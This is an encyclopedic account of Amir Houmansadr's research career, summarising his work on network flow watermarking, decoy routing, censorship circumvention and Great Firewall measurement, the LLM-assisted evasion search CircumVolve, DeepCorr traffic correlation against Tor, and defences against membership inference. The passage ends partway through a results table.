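# Amir Houmansadr: career and research in network privacy and AI security

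## Doctoral and postdoctoral work at Illinois and Texas, to 2014

Amir Houmansadr is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He works on Internet censorship, on what an observer can learn from encrypted traffic, and on the security and privacy of artificial intelligence. UMass Amherst lists him as head of the Secure, Private Internet (SPIN) Research Group and joint head of the UMass AI Security Lab.

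The dates here come from Houmansadr's university web page. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Aryamehr University of Technology and his doctorate, in 2012, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. On 9 July 2012 he joined the University of Texas at Austin as a postdoctoral researcher. He moved to UMass Amherst as an assistant professor in fall 2014, gained tenure in September 2019 and became a full professor on 1 September 2025.

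Some terms recur throughout his work. A network flow is the sequence of packets in one connection between two computers. Traffic analysis means learning about encrypted communication from the size, timing and direction of packets, without reading the content. Censorship circumvention means reaching Internet content that a state or network operator blocks. His later research on machine learning also involves membership inference and federated learning. Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Federated learning means training a shared model from updates that many devices compute, without collecting their raw data.

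### Watermarks for network flows

His earliest papers in the dblp bibliography, from 2005 and 2006, are about hidden marks in video. At Illinois he applied the idea to network traffic. Academic Tree, a database of who trained whom, lists Nikita Borisov as his doctoral adviser and *Design, analysis, and implementation of effective network flow watermarking schemes* as his thesis.

Some intruders hide their origin by relaying connections through machines they have already broken into, known as stepping stones. To find one, a company has to notice that a flow leaving its network carries the same communication as a flow that came in. Because encryption hides the content, the company can compare only packet sizes, counts and timings. The same matching threatens users of Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through a chain of relays, because anyone who links the flow going in with the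 flow coming out has undone the anonymity.

An observer can match flows passively by recording timings at both ends, but this may take thousands of packets before the error rate is tolerable. In flow watermarking, the active alternative, a router slightly delays some packets so that the flow carries a recognisable pattern. The early watermarks were "blind", meaning that the detector had the pattern but no information about the original flow. The pattern therefore needed delays of hundreds of milliseconds to be detectable, which annoyed legitimate users and could alert an intruder. Houmansadr helped to expose such weaknesses with Negar Kiyavash and Borisov, publishing attacks on the early schemes in 2008 and returning to them in *Multi-Flow Attacks Against Network Flow Watermarks* (2012).

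Their own design, RAINBOW, first appeared at a conference in 2009. Houmansadr, Kiyavash and Borisov (2012) analysed it more fully in *Non-blind watermarking of network flows*. RAINBOW is non-blind because the router, before marking a flow, records the gaps between its packets in a database that the detector can read. The router then lengthens or shortens each gap by a small fixed amount *a*, using a secret random seed to choose which. The detector can subtract the original gaps, so the mark can be much fainter.

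For example, four packets might arrive at 0, 20, 55 and 105 milliseconds, with gaps of 20, 35 and 50. A pattern of +5, −5, +5 changes the gaps to 25, 30 and 55, so the packets leave at 0, 25, 55 and 110 milliseconds, and the router holds only the second and fourth, for 5 milliseconds each. This works because the running total of the pattern (5, 0, 5) never falls below zero. If the pattern had started with −5, the second packet would have had to leave at 15 milliseconds, 5 milliseconds before it arrived. To prevent this, the router delays the first packet by *w*₀. Packet *i* then waits *w*₀ plus the sum of the pattern so far, and *w*₀ must be large enough that no wait is negative. The router generates the whole pattern in advance, so it can compute the delay it needs, or pick another seed if that delay is too long. Long patterns can need a substantial delay, because over a hundred random steps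 of 10 milliseconds the running total often falls tens of milliseconds below zero.

On the way to the detector the network adds jitter, small random changes in the gaps. Suppose the marked gaps arrive as 27, 29 and 54. Subtracting the recorded gaps leaves 7, −6 and 4, whose signs match the pattern. An unmarked flow with the same original gaps and the same jitter would leave 2, −1 and −1. The detector scores the match by correlation:

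D = Σ f(yᵢ − wᵢ/2) · sgn(wᵢ)

yᵢ is the received gap minus the recorded gap, wᵢ is the pattern, and f clips each term to between −*a*/2 and +*a*/2 so that one badly delayed packet cannot determine the result. The marked flow scores 6.5, above the threshold near zero, and the unmarked flow scores −4.5, below it.

Watermarks are useful because an unmarked flow can have the same gaps as the marked one. Two people who load the same web page produce very similar timings, and if the timings are identical, even the best passive detector can only guess. Houmansadr and colleagues compared passive and watermark detectors using the exponent E in a bound on the error rate, e^(−nE), where n is the number of gaps. For flows with independent timings, E is 1.064 for the best passive detector and 1.068 for the best watermark detector, so the watermark offers no practical gain. For identical flows, E is 0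 for the passive detector and 0.0945 for the watermark detector, which keeps the watermark detector's error below one in ten thousand over a hundred gaps.

They then simulated the detectors on recorded Internet traffic from January 2009, using 10,000 pairs of unrelated flows for each type of traffic. The table gives the share of pairs that each detector wrongly linked.

| Traffic | Packets observed | RAINBOW detector | Passive detector |
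|---|---|---|---|
| Secure web (HTTPS) | 25 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Secure web (HTTPS) | 100 | 0 | 0.23% |
| Email (SMTP) | 25 | 0.08% | 0.30% |
| Email (SMTP) | 100 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Remote login (SSH) | 25 | 0.24% | 10.31% |
| Remote login (SSH) | 100 | 0 | 8.61% |

Passive matching performs worst on remote login traffic, which Houmansadr and colleagues attribute to similarities in how people type. With 100 packets and a 10-millisecond mark, RAINBOW missed about 0.3% of linked web and email flows; with marks of 15 milliseconds or more, it missed none. On repeated visits to the same websites, again with 100 packets, the passive detector's false-positive rate ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the site, while RAINBOW produced no false positives. Each website figure comes from only 100 runs, so the tests could have missed a true false-positive rate of about 1%.

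These results do not fully support the claim of invisibility. Houmansadr and his coauthors describe RAINBOW's delays as a few milliseconds, about the size of natural jitter, but the tests used marks of 10 to 30 milliseconds. They also concede that an intruder willing to add large delays or dummy packets can destroy the mark. A non-blind detector scales badly because it must compare each outgoing flow with every recorded one. A later blind scheme, SWIRL (2011), addressed the scaling problem. *A highly optimized flow-correlation attack* (2013) expands the name as "Scalable Watermark that is Invisible and Resilient to packet Losses". Houmansadr returned to matching flows in 2018 with DeepCorr, which uses a neural network for the comparison.

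### Cirripede and decoy routing

With Borisov he also worked on the opposite problem of keeping a censor from recognising a flow. The usual circumvention tool is a proxy, a computer outside the country that fetches blocked pages for the user. A censor who learns the proxy's address can block it with one firewall rule.

Decoy routing avoids relying on a proxy address that a censor could block. The user opens a connection to a permitted foreign website and hides a signal in it. A cooperating router along the path recognises the signal and diverts the connection to the blocked site. The censor sees only a visit to the permitted site. To cut off the service, the censor would have to block every destination whose traffic crosses that router, and an operator can place the router where many routes meet.

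Houmansadr published Cirripede in 2011 with Giang Nguyen, Matthew Caesar and Borisov. It was one of three such designs that year, along with Telex and Decoy Routing, and *Routing Around Decoys* (Schuchard, Geddes and colleagues, 2012) describes the three as independent inventions. Decoy Routing needed a separate channel to give its users a secret beforehand. Telex and Cirripede instead passed the start-up information through a covert channel inside ordinary traffic, and Cirripede added a stage in which the client first registers with the system.

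All three needed Internet service providers to install new equipment to help strangers in other countries. In *IP over Voice-over-IP for censorship circumvention*, Houmansadr, Riedl and colleagues (2012) judged this unlikely in the short term unless the providers had a financial motive. They offered a different kind of tool, FreeWave, that needed no one's cooperation.

### The case against imitation

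By then other designers were disguising Tor traffic, which has a recognisable look, as something a censor would hesitate to block, such as Skype calls or web browsing. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Vitaly Shmatikov tested three of these "parrot" systems in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013). SkypeMorph imitated Skype video calls, StegoTorus imitated Skype or ordinary web traffic, and CensorSpoofer, which Houmansadr had co-authored, imitated Internet phone calls that use an open standard called SIP. *The Parrot is Dead* was the first of three papers that he and Shmatikov wrote together in 2013 and 2014, followed by *No Direction Home* and a paper on CloudTransport, a circumvention system that uses cloud storage.

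Houmansadr and colleagues argue that an imitator has to reproduce everything a censor could observe about the real program, because the censor needs only one discrepancy to detect it. They list twelve requirements, which include reproducing the side connections that run next to the main one, how each connection reacts when something disturbs another, the replies to malformed messages, and the adjustments a program makes when packets go missing. Since no program follows its standard perfectly, the imitator must also copy a particular version of a particular program, "down to every last bug, whether known or unknown".

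SkypeMorph matched the packet sizes and timings of a Skype video call and reproduced Skype's login traffic. But SkypeMorph and StegoTorus both lacked the second connection, for control messages, that always accompanies a genuine call. They also lacked a header field that every genuine Skype data packet carries. A Wi-Fi operator could check a single call for both flaws.

Houmansadr and his coauthors also considered improved imitations, with a dummy control connection and correct headers, and concluded that a censor could still detect them. If the censor drops a few packets from a real Skype call, activity on the control connection jumps at once, and if the censor cuts that connection, the call ends. A dummy connection doesn't reproduce this behavior because it isn't linked to the call. The censor could also try to use a suspected machine as a Skype relay, which wouldn't work with an imitation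 because it doesn't run Skype.

StegoTorus did worse as a web server. It hid data in PDF files that lacked the table recording where each part of the file begins, a flaw that a simple scan of passing traffic can detect. In tests with nine kinds of request, it did not respond to six. When asked for a page that did not exist, it reported success, whereas a real server returns a "404 Not Found" error.

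CensorSpoofer's flaw was in its design. Its server forged the return address on its packets so that they seemed to come from an uninvolved computer, the dummy host. A censor could test for this by sending that computer a phone-call request. A real SIP program would reply with "ringing", "busy" or an error message, but the dummy host would not reply, and CensorSpoofer could not forge a reply to a message it never received. It could have used only dummy hosts that run a SIP program, but Houmansadr and his coauthors found none when they probed 10,000 random addresses.

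Houmansadr and colleagues cited cases in which censors had already gone to this trouble. In 2011 Chinese censors could identify new Tor bridges, the unlisted entry points to the network, within ten minutes by probing them. Iran blocked Tor for weeks after noticing one unusual number in its encryption set-up. Both methods search for a local oddity and take few resources, whereas the parrots' designers had prepared for large-scale statistical analysis. They concluded that a bad imitation may put its users at greater risk than plain Tor because it is easier to single out.

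The evidence against the three prototypes is hard to dispute, but the wider verdict that imitation is "fundamentally flawed" rests more on a long list of requirements than on experiment. Most of the tests also ran on only a handful of computers, so they don't show how many genuine callers a national firewall would cut off by mistake. The paper won the Best Practical Paper award at the 2013 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and people who build such tools noticed it. Kadianakis (2013) wrote on Tor's public mailing list that it had made him more doubtful about emulation, and that he had begun to think about tools that would run a real browser at one end and a real web server at the other.

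### FreeWave and its critics

The authors also recommended running the real program, and gave FreeWave as one example. FreeWave works like an old telephone modem. Software on the user's computer turns Internet data into sound and feeds it to Skype through a virtual sound card, as if it came from a microphone. Skype encrypts the call and carries it to a FreeWave server abroad, where a matching modem turns the sound back into data and a proxy fetches the requested page.

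The FreeWave server's Skype name can be public, because encryption hides whom the user is calling. To also hide the server's network address, Houmansadr and colleagues put the server behind a firewall. Skype would then route the call through other users' machines, known as supernodes, and the censor would see only a connection to one of those. To block FreeWave, a censor would have to block every Internet calling service, since FreeWave could switch from Skype to another.

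This design makes browsing slow. In the tests, each sound symbol carried four bits, half of them for error correction. At 9,600 symbols a second, that gives 19.2 kilobits of data a second, which the prototype achieved between a server near Indianapolis and a client connecting through Chicago. It reached 16 kilobits a second when the client connected through Łódź, Poland. The authors call this convenient for regular browsing, but a one-megabyte page takes about seven minutes to load at 19.2 kilobits a second.

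In *Cover Your ACKs*, Geddes, Schuchard and Hopper (2013) accepted that running a real program avoids the problems of imitating one, but argued that the hidden traffic still does not fit its cover. First, Skype tries to reach the other party directly before resorting to supernodes, and that attempt reveals the server's address. Second, a phone call remains intelligible if some packets are lost, while a data connection needs every bit. A censor can therefore degrade all calls slightly, within what callers will tolerate, and break only the hidden connections. Against SkypeMorph, dropping a few well-chosen packets and duplicating 5% of the rest stalled a transfer indefinitely without hurting voice quality.

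Their third objection concerns the sound itself. Skype's encoder produces packets whose length varies with the audio, and encryption does not hide the length. Geddes and colleagues rebuilt the modulator from its published description, because patents restricted access to the original, and played its output over Skype alongside 44 recordings of speech in five languages. The modem's packet lengths varied far less than those of speech. This contradicts the FreeWave paper's claim that its calls would be indistinguishable from ordinary ones. *The Parrot is Dead* had acknowledged that packet sizes might give such systems away, but expected detection to require large-scale analysis.

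Running the real program therefore removes one large class of giveaways but leaves another. The second objection still applies to newer tools that send hidden traffic through real video-call channels. Sun and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Differential Degradation Vulnerabilities in Censorship Circumvention Systems* that a censor can worsen the network in ways that hurt the hidden traffic much more than the call.

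### The cost of routing around decoys

Decoy routing works only if traffic passes through a decoy router, and Schuchard and colleagues had meanwhile argued that a censor can defeat it by choosing routes that avoid these routers. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. A well-connected country such as China usually has several paths to any destination, so its networks could use only those without decoys.

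In *No Direction Home* (2014), Houmansadr, Wong and Shmatikov examined what would happen if China routed its traffic around decoys. Some destinations would become unreachable because every path to them crosses a decoy. Others would be reachable only by slower or more expensive paths, and some Chinese networks would have to carry traffic they were not built for.

The loss depends heavily on where the decoys sit. The earlier study placed them at random, but about 86% of autonomous systems are at the edge of the Internet and carry no traffic for others, so random placement wastes most of them. According to a catalogue of research findings by Lantern, a developer of circumvention software, decoys in 2% of networks cut China off from 4% of Internet destinations in the earlier study, but from 30% if they sit on the routes it uses most. Smaller countries lose more; in Lantern's summary, well-placed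 decoys in 1% of networks cut China off from 18% of destinations, Venezuela from 54% and Syria from 87%.

For the destinations that remain, Lantern reports that average delay from China rises more than fourfold even when the placement favours the censor, and up to eightfold when it does not. Many of the remaining routes also break the usual commercial arrangement, in which networks are paid to carry other people's traffic. According to Lantern, random placement in 2% of networks would force 59 Chinese edge networks to start carrying traffic for others, where only 30 did so before. One existing carrier would face about 122 times its normal load, and the peak in the most extreme scenario was 2,800 times the normal load.

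These figures are strong evidence against "easily", the word Houmansadr and his co-authors used to summarise the earlier claim. They matter less for a government willing to accept the consequences. *The Parrot is Dead* mentions Egypt and Libya, which had disconnected themselves from the Internet altogether. The figures also assume that someone can persuade a few percent of the world's networks, including large carriers, to host decoys. *The Devil’s in The Details* (2017), a later study of placement, estimated that existing proposals would need about 850 networks for China alone if they were to leave no way around the decoys. It suggested covering only the paths to the permitted websites that users pretend to visit. By then Houmansadr was at UMass Amherst, where he had won a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation in 2016 and was still working on decoy routing.

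## Research on Internet censorship at UMass Amherst, 2014 to 2026

Houmansadr won a Google Faculty Research Award in 2015. In 2016 the National Science Foundation gave him its CAREER award for early-career academics, worth $581,458 over five years. According to the Daily Collegian, the student newspaper at UMass Amherst, he planned to study how censorship systems work and to develop a formal framework that other researchers could use to design new tools.

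He told the newspaper that he had worked mostly on anonymity until the Arab Spring of 2011, when opposition movements used the Internet to organise and researchers began studying how to get people past blocks. He said that realistic evaluation was a major difficulty because researchers have no technical information about what censors run. They can infer something from trends and their own studies, but the only real test of a tool is to watch it in use. He was also reluctant to recruit volunteers as testers, because "there's an inherent risk in working with us". His group's later studies of the Great Firewall, China's national Internet filtering system, probe the equipment from outside by sending test traffic through it and observing what it blocks.

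Houmansadr approached circumvention by exploiting changes in the Internet's architecture. If a forbidden application shares a cloud service with many harmless ones, a censor may be unable to block it without blocking the others, which would be unpopular.

### CacheBrowser and collateral damage

CacheBrowser applied this idea to websites. Houmansadr built it with John Holowczak, who had recently been an undergraduate at UMass Amherst, and presented it at a 2017 meeting of the foundation's security grant-holders.

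Most large websites pay a content delivery network, a company such as Akamai, to keep copies of their pages on servers around the world. Before a browser can load a page, it looks up a numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory. The delivery network supplies the address of a suitable server, usually one nearby.

In *CacheBrowser*, Holowczak and Houmansadr (2015) used a computer inside China to examine how the country blocks such pages. The firewall mostly forged the directory's answers, so the browser received a wrong address. It did not block the numerical address of any shared server they tested. They attribute this to the collateral damage it would cause, since blocking a server for one forbidden page also blocks every permitted site on it. Akamai had 170,000 servers and could reassign visitors every minute, so the censor could not single out a few servers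 used only for the forbidden site.

CacheBrowser avoids forged DNS answers by not using DNS to find blocked sites. It keeps its own list of which content delivery network hosts each site, along with the addresses of some of that network's servers, and connects to one directly. Encryption is supposed to hide which of the server's many sites the user wants. Because no proxy relays the page, CacheBrowser was considerably faster than Tor in tests from Amherst, although the researchers were not allowed to run Tor on their Chinese machine for comparison. Among the world's 1,000 most popular sites, 82% of those that were blocked already used a content delivery network.

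In MIT Technology Review's *Browser Plug-in Punches an Unfixable Hole in China's Great Firewall* (2015), Houmansadr said that censors would "have to block thousands or millions of other webpages". A pseudonymous member of GreatFire, a non-profit that tracks Chinese censorship, agreed that cutting off content delivery networks would harm China too much. But in November 2014, to block a copy of a site called FreeWeibo, the firewall had forged DNS answers for an entire domain belonging to the delivery network EdgeCast, which also took down the online portal of the bank HSBC. Holowczak and Houmansadr treat this as an accident. The incident shows that blocking a delivery network's domain does cause collateral damage, but also that a censor will sometimes do it.

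CacheBrowser had other limits. It could reliably open only encrypted sites on a delivery network that did not fully cooperate with the censor. Akamai cooperated in part. Its servers inside China refused to deliver forbidden pages, but those elsewhere delivered them. The owner of any other blocked site would have to move it to a suitable network. The design also assumed that censors would not block a whole delivery network, and it did not address traffic analysis.

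After about a year, Houmansadr's own group showed how to close the "unfixable" hole. Zolfaghari and Houmansadr (2016), in *Practical Censorship Evasion Leveraging Content Delivery Networks*, found that a censor with standard equipment could detect and block CacheBrowser on all seven major networks they examined. A server that hosts many sites has to know which site's security certificate to present. The browser often names the site in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), which was unencrypted at the time. In other set-ups, the certificate itself named the site, or the site had its own IP address. A censor needs to inspect only one packet per connection to read the SNI field or the certificate.

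This contradicts the 2015 paper's conclusion that blocking encrypted pages on these networks was "technically impossible" without the network's cooperation. Blocking still causes collateral damage when a censor can't tell forbidden traffic from permitted traffic, but a leaked site name is enough to tell them apart. Zolfaghari and Houmansadr designed a replacement, CDNReaper, that removes the leaks in a different way for each delivery network. It also changes which parts of a page the browser requests, to stop a censor from recognising the page by its components.

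CDNReaper still couldn't open every site. *MassBrowser* (Nasr, Zolfaghari and Houmansadr, 2018) described a more general tool based on "the separation of properties", the principle that a circumvention system should concentrate on circumvention and not also try to provide properties such as anonymity, which many users may not need.

His group also continued the debate over decoy routing. In *Game of Decoys* (2016), Milad Nasr and Houmansadr used game theory to model a contest in which one side chooses where to put decoy routers and the censor chooses the best routes around them. Earlier studies had fixed one or both strategies by rule of thumb. *The Waterfall of Liberty* (2017), by Nasr, Zolfaghari and Houmansadr, proposed a new design, Waterfall, which put decoys only on the return path, because a censor can choose the routes by which traffic leaves its networks but has much less control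 over how the replies come back. These routers never see what the user sends, so the user's hidden requests have to reach them inside the permitted website's replies. Waterfall made rerouting harder for the censor, but it still depended on volunteer Internet providers.

### How the firewall detects fully encrypted traffic

Some circumvention protocols, such as Shadowsocks, VMess and Obfs4, try to make their traffic unrecognizable rather than imitate another protocol. They encrypt every byte they send, including the opening bytes that would identify most protocols, so a filter that searches for known patterns finds none. China had long probed suspected servers, such as Tor bridges, but in early November 2021 it began blocking these protocols in real time by observing traffic alone. In a statement from UMass Amherst, Houmansadr said, "How could that be even possible?"

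A pseudonymous graduate student in Houmansadr's group led the study *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023), with collaborators from the University of Colorado Boulder, the University of Maryland, the circumvention project V2Ray, and GFW Report, a group of independent researchers who study the firewall. The team inferred the firewall's rules from measurements and scanned the Internet to learn which traffic and addresses it inspected. They also simulated the rules on live traffic at a university to estimate how much ordinary traffic the rules would block by mistake.

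The researchers found that the firewall exempts traffic that is unlikely to be fully encrypted and blocks the rest, rather than defining fully encrypted traffic directly. One exemption covers connections that open like a common protocol. Another depends on the share of bits set to 1. Well-encrypted data look random, so about half the bits are 1, while ordinary data often depart from half. Other exemptions depend on the number, proportion and position of printable characters, such as letters, digits and punctuation. Only 95 of the 256 possible byte values are printable, so printable characters make up about 37% of random data but nearly all of an unencrypted English text.

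In 2015 Holowczak and Houmansadr had seen no evidence that real censors used statistical traffic analysis on a large scale, which they attributed to the computing power it required and its many false alarms. The firewall's designers chose these crude tests, which each take very little computing power, and accepted the false alarms. The researchers estimate that the rules could block about 0.6% of normal Internet traffic if China applied them broadly. That would be a lot of traffic for a whole country, though the estimate comes from one university's network, where the mix of traffic may differ from China's.

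The researchers used the rules to find several ways around them, which they shared with developers of circumvention tools. According to the paper's abstract, this helped millions of users; the university's statement puts the figure at tens of millions in China and Iran. Both figures are hard to check because the developers of such tools seldom know who their users are.

The study has won more recognition than any of the group's other censorship papers since 2014. It took first place in the CSAW 2023 Applied Research Competition, and FOCI, an Internet freedom research community, named it the best practical paper of 2023. It won a 2024 Applied Networking Research Prize from the research arm of the Internet's main standards body. In 2025, according to UMass Amherst's *Cybersecurity Institute’s SPIN Research Group Earns Recognition for Work on Internet Freedom*, it was a runner-up for the Caspar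 Bowden Award, a leading prize in privacy research.

### Wallbleed and the blocking of QUIC

The group's *Wallbleed*, which won FOCI's 2025 Best Practical Paper Award, reports a flaw in the Great Firewall's software. When the firewall processed certain kinds of traffic, it sent back small fragments of its internal memory. This gave researchers a rare view of the firewall's internals, since they can normally see only whether a connection succeeds.

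The other 2025 study concerns the SNI field that had exposed CacheBrowser. QUIC, a newer protocol for loading web pages, encrypts even the first packet of a connection, which carries the site's name. But both ends need a key before they have exchanged any secret, so they derive it from information that anyone watching can see. A censor willing to devote the computing power can derive the same key.

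In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) found that the firewall has blocked QUIC connections to certain domains since 7 April 2024. It decrypts the opening packets of QUIC connections on a large scale and checks them against a separate blocklist for QUIC. The computation needed for decryption makes blocking less effective even under moderate traffic. More seriously, an attacker could misuse the system to cut off UDP traffic, which QUIC uses, between almost any computer in China and one abroad, including connections its operators had no wish to censor.

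Zohaib and colleagues worked with developers to add countermeasures to a leading web browser, a widely used QUIC library and all the major circumvention tools that use QUIC. Their paper received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium.

### CircumVolve

In these studies, people had to work out by hand what the firewall was doing and then devise a response, which can take weeks or months. CircumVolve uses a large language model for much of the search. According to UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship*, two of Houmansadr's doctoral students, Ali Zohaib and Jade Sheffey, developed it. The group presented it with co-authors from Colorado and GFW Report in November 2026 at CCS, a major computer security conference.

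Levin (2020), in *Combatting nation-state censorship*, had already described automated search with Geneva, a genetic algorithm that had found dozens of ways past censors in China, India, Iran and Kazakhstan. But Geneva combines a fixed set of packet operations and cannot change the encrypted contents of a protocol such as QUIC. A language model can change them by writing ordinary code that performs the encryption.

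According to *CircumVolve, a study using large language models to search for censorship evasion* (2026), a news summary of the paper, each candidate strategy is a short Python program. The model rewrites the program, the system runs it against a filter, and the versions that score well go into the next round. The model receives the score, any error messages, and a readable version of the packets. Houmansadr compared the process to natural selection.

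A program scores highly only if it gets a request past the filter and receives the correct reply from the destination server. The second condition is needed because the easiest way to pass the filter is to delete the forbidden site's name, which makes the request useless.

The researchers tested programs on OpenGFW, open-source software that simulates a censor and let them trace why a strategy works, and on real networks in China, Iran, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. They reached the real networks through rented servers that they controlled, so they didn't need to ask volunteers to take the risk that had worried Houmansadr in 2016. They covered five protocols, each in two or three countries, and finished the Iranian tests before the national Internet shutdown of 28 February 2026.

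CircumVolve found 47 distinct strategies, 27 of which the researchers had not seen in earlier work, and at least one for every protocol they tested in each country. In a Chinese-language report, China Digital Times (2026), a site that follows Chinese censorship, gives the number by country:

| Country | Successful strategies |
|---|---|
| China | 34 |
| Iran | 20 |
| Pakistan | 17 |
| Kazakhstan | 10 |

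The numbers add up to 81, so many of the strategies must have worked in more than one country. The researchers did not test the same protocols everywhere, so these results do not show that China's firewall is the weakest. When China's equipment detects a forbidden name in a QUIC connection, it lets the packet containing it through and drops the ones that follow, while the equipment in Pakistan and Kazakhstan drops that packet as well.

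In successful runs, the median cost of using the model to find the first working strategy was less than $1. A hundred rounds cost about $10, so a typical successful run needed fewer than about ten rounds. The median excludes failed runs, the rented servers, and the time specialists spent writing the prompts and scoring rules. Still, even several failed runs would cost little compared with weeks of expert work.

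All the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so they can't show how much the result depends on that model. CircumVolve rewrote only the first packet of a connection for QUIC and for TLS, the encryption used by ordinary secure websites. The researchers did not test fully encrypted protocols, the subject of the 2023 study. The rented servers were in data centres, and a censor may treat home or mobile connections differently.

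Testing could alert a censor because it sends malformed packets. Faisal (2026), in *$1 of GPT-5.1 Tokens Found New Ways Around China's Great Firewall*, reports that each test used little data and that the system waited 25 to 45 seconds between tests. That may not be enough to avoid detection, because in experiments for DeResistor, a system that disguises this kind of testing, a machine-learning detector could recognise a client after two test connections.

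The strategies help users only when developers add them to circumvention tools. The group has begun working with VPN providers and hopes eventually to automate the whole process, from measuring a block to finding a way past it. Zohaib, Sheffey, Houmansadr and Mingshi Wu of GFW Report wrote two other papers from 2026 on measuring censorship, both listed by the privacy conference PETS (2026). *CensorAlert* uses language-model agents to collect and analyse reports of censorship. *Geedge Cases* draws on a leak from Geedge Networks, a Chinese supplier of censorship equipment. Houmansadr had said that researchers lacked this kind of inside information.

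The CircumVolve researchers released their code, prompts and successful strategies, and they acknowledge that this may help censors close the gaps before circumvention tools can use them. They argue that "well-resourced censors can independently identify these techniques" and that censors often need months to deploy a new technique. They also think evaders have a lasting advantage, because a censor must interpret every protocol perfectly and one overlooked case is enough to evade it.

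The first reply is convincing for China, which already decrypts QUIC nationwide, but less so for a government that buys its equipment and has few specialists. The months of delay help users only if tool developers move faster than censors. According to the news summary, a censor could also run the same inexpensive search on its own equipment, and then the advantage would depend on how quickly each side acts on what it finds.

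## The move into machine learning privacy, 2018 to 2022

In July 2018, CCS accepted two papers that Houmansadr had written with Milad Nasr, a student he supervised. Nasr had begun graduate work at UMass Amherst in fall 2015, and their earlier joint papers covered decoy routing and traffic analysis. One of the new papers used a neural network to break the anonymity of Tor. The other, written with Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore, examined what can be learned from a neural network about the people in its training data.

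### DeepCorr

Earlier attacks on Tor used standard statistics to match the flows entering and leaving the network by their timings and sizes. Congestion on Tor's relays distorts both, so these attacks needed long recordings. RAPTOR, the best of them, needed about 100 megabytes from each flow, collected over five minutes.

In *DeepCorr* (2018), Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr trained a neural network to learn how Tor distorts traffic. For each pair of flows, the input is an eight-row table of packet sizes and the gaps between packets, in both directions for both flows. One layer of filters compares matching rows, such as the upload timings of the two flows, and the next combines timings with sizes. The remaining layers estimate the probability that the flows belong to the same connection, and the attacker chooses the threshold for declaring a match. DeepCorr only records traffic, so its targets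 cannot detect it, whereas they might detect a flow watermark.

The researchers visited 50,000 popular websites over the live Tor network and recorded both ends of each connection on their own machines. They trained DeepCorr on half the connections, which took about a day on one graphics card, and tested it on the other half.

With 900 packets from each flow, DeepCorr was 96% accurate and RAPTOR was 4% accurate. The comparison followed RAPTOR's set-up, in which the attacker picks the best match among 50 flows, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. RAPTOR reached 95% accuracy with 100 megabytes per flow, but DeepCorr reached 100% with about 3 megabytes.

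A real attacker would face far more than 50 flows. In a test on about 25,000 connections, using 300 packets from each flow, DeepCorr found about 80% of the true pairs while wrongly linking one in a thousand unrelated pairs. Earlier methods found less than 5% at that error rate. With 25,000 flows leaving the network, that rate would still produce about 25 false matches for each entering flow. Nasr and colleagues show that the error rate stays constant as the number of flows grows, so the number of false matches per flow grows too. With longer recordings of 450 packets, DeepCorr found 95% of true pairs at the same error rate.

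DeepCorr worked equally well on routes and websites that were not in its training data. Its scores for true pairs began to fall after about three weeks, so an attacker would have to retrain it about once a month. The researchers also tested it on stepping stones, the problem Houmansadr's early watermarks were designed to address. It did about as well as his older statistical detectors on a stable network, and much better on a noisy one that dropped 1% of packets.

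The natural defence is to disguise timings and sizes. When the researchers turned on a mode of the Obfs4 protocol that does this, DeepCorr found only about 10% of true pairs. They had trained it on only 400 flows for this test, to avoid overloading Tor's scarce bridges, so a real attacker would probably do better. DeepCorr was a finalist in the CSAW Applied Research Competition in 2019. By 2021, according to dblp, the same three researchers had published a defence against neural-network traffic analysis that works by perturbing the traffic.

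### How membership inference works

Shokri had published the original membership inference attack on machine learning models in 2017, with co-authors including Vitaly Shmatikov, who had also co-written *The Parrot is Dead*. The attack works because a model tends to be more accurate and more confident on records from its training data than on new ones. The attacker submits a record and guesses from the model's output whether it was a member of the training data. If that data came from a hospital, correctly identifying a member reveals that someone was a patient there.

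Suppose an attack flags 80 of 100 members and 30 of 100 non-members. It correctly classifies 80 members and 70 non-members, so its accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Its advantage is the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags, or 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Tossing a coin would give an accuracy of 50% and an advantage of zero.

Even a crude attack can work. One model in the 2018 paper, which sorted shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases, classified all of its training records correctly but only 80.1% of new ones. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model is right would identify every member but also wrongly flag 80.1% of non-members, for an accuracy of about 60%.

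### Adversarial regularization and self-distillation

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, proposed to train a model against an attacker from the start. They wrote the problem as a game:

min_f [ L_D(f) + λ · max_h G(h) ]

Here f is the model and L_D(f) is its average error on the training set D. The attacker is a second neural network, h, which estimates the probability that a record is a member. Its gain is

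G(h) = ½ · average of log h over D + ½ · average of log(1 − h) over D′

where D′ is a reference set of similar records on which f does not train directly. A perfect attacker would score 0, and one that always answers 0.5 would score −0.69. The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to privacy over accuracy.

Training alternates between several steps that improve the attacker against the current model and one step that lowers both the model's error and the attacker's gain. In theory, if both networks are flexible enough, this ends when the model's outputs on members and non-members have the same distribution, so that someone who sees only the outputs can do no better than guess who is a member.

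The table gives results without and with the defence. Purchase100 is the shopping data, Texas100 is hospital discharge records, and CIFAR100 is a set of small images. The researchers trained two standard networks, AlexNet and DenseNet, on CIFAR100. The last column shows the result of the crude attack described above, calculated from the paper's training and test accuracies.

| Data and model | Accuracy on new records | Reported attack accuracy | Crude attack accuracy |
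|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 80.1% → 76.5% | 67.6% → 51.6% | 60.0% → 57.9% |
| Texas100 | 51.9% → 47.5% | 63.0% → 51.0% | 64.9% → 53.8% |
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 44.7% → 43.6% | 53.2% → 50.7% | 77.2% → 61.4% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 70.6% → 67.6% | 54.5% → 51.0% | 64.7% → 56.4% |

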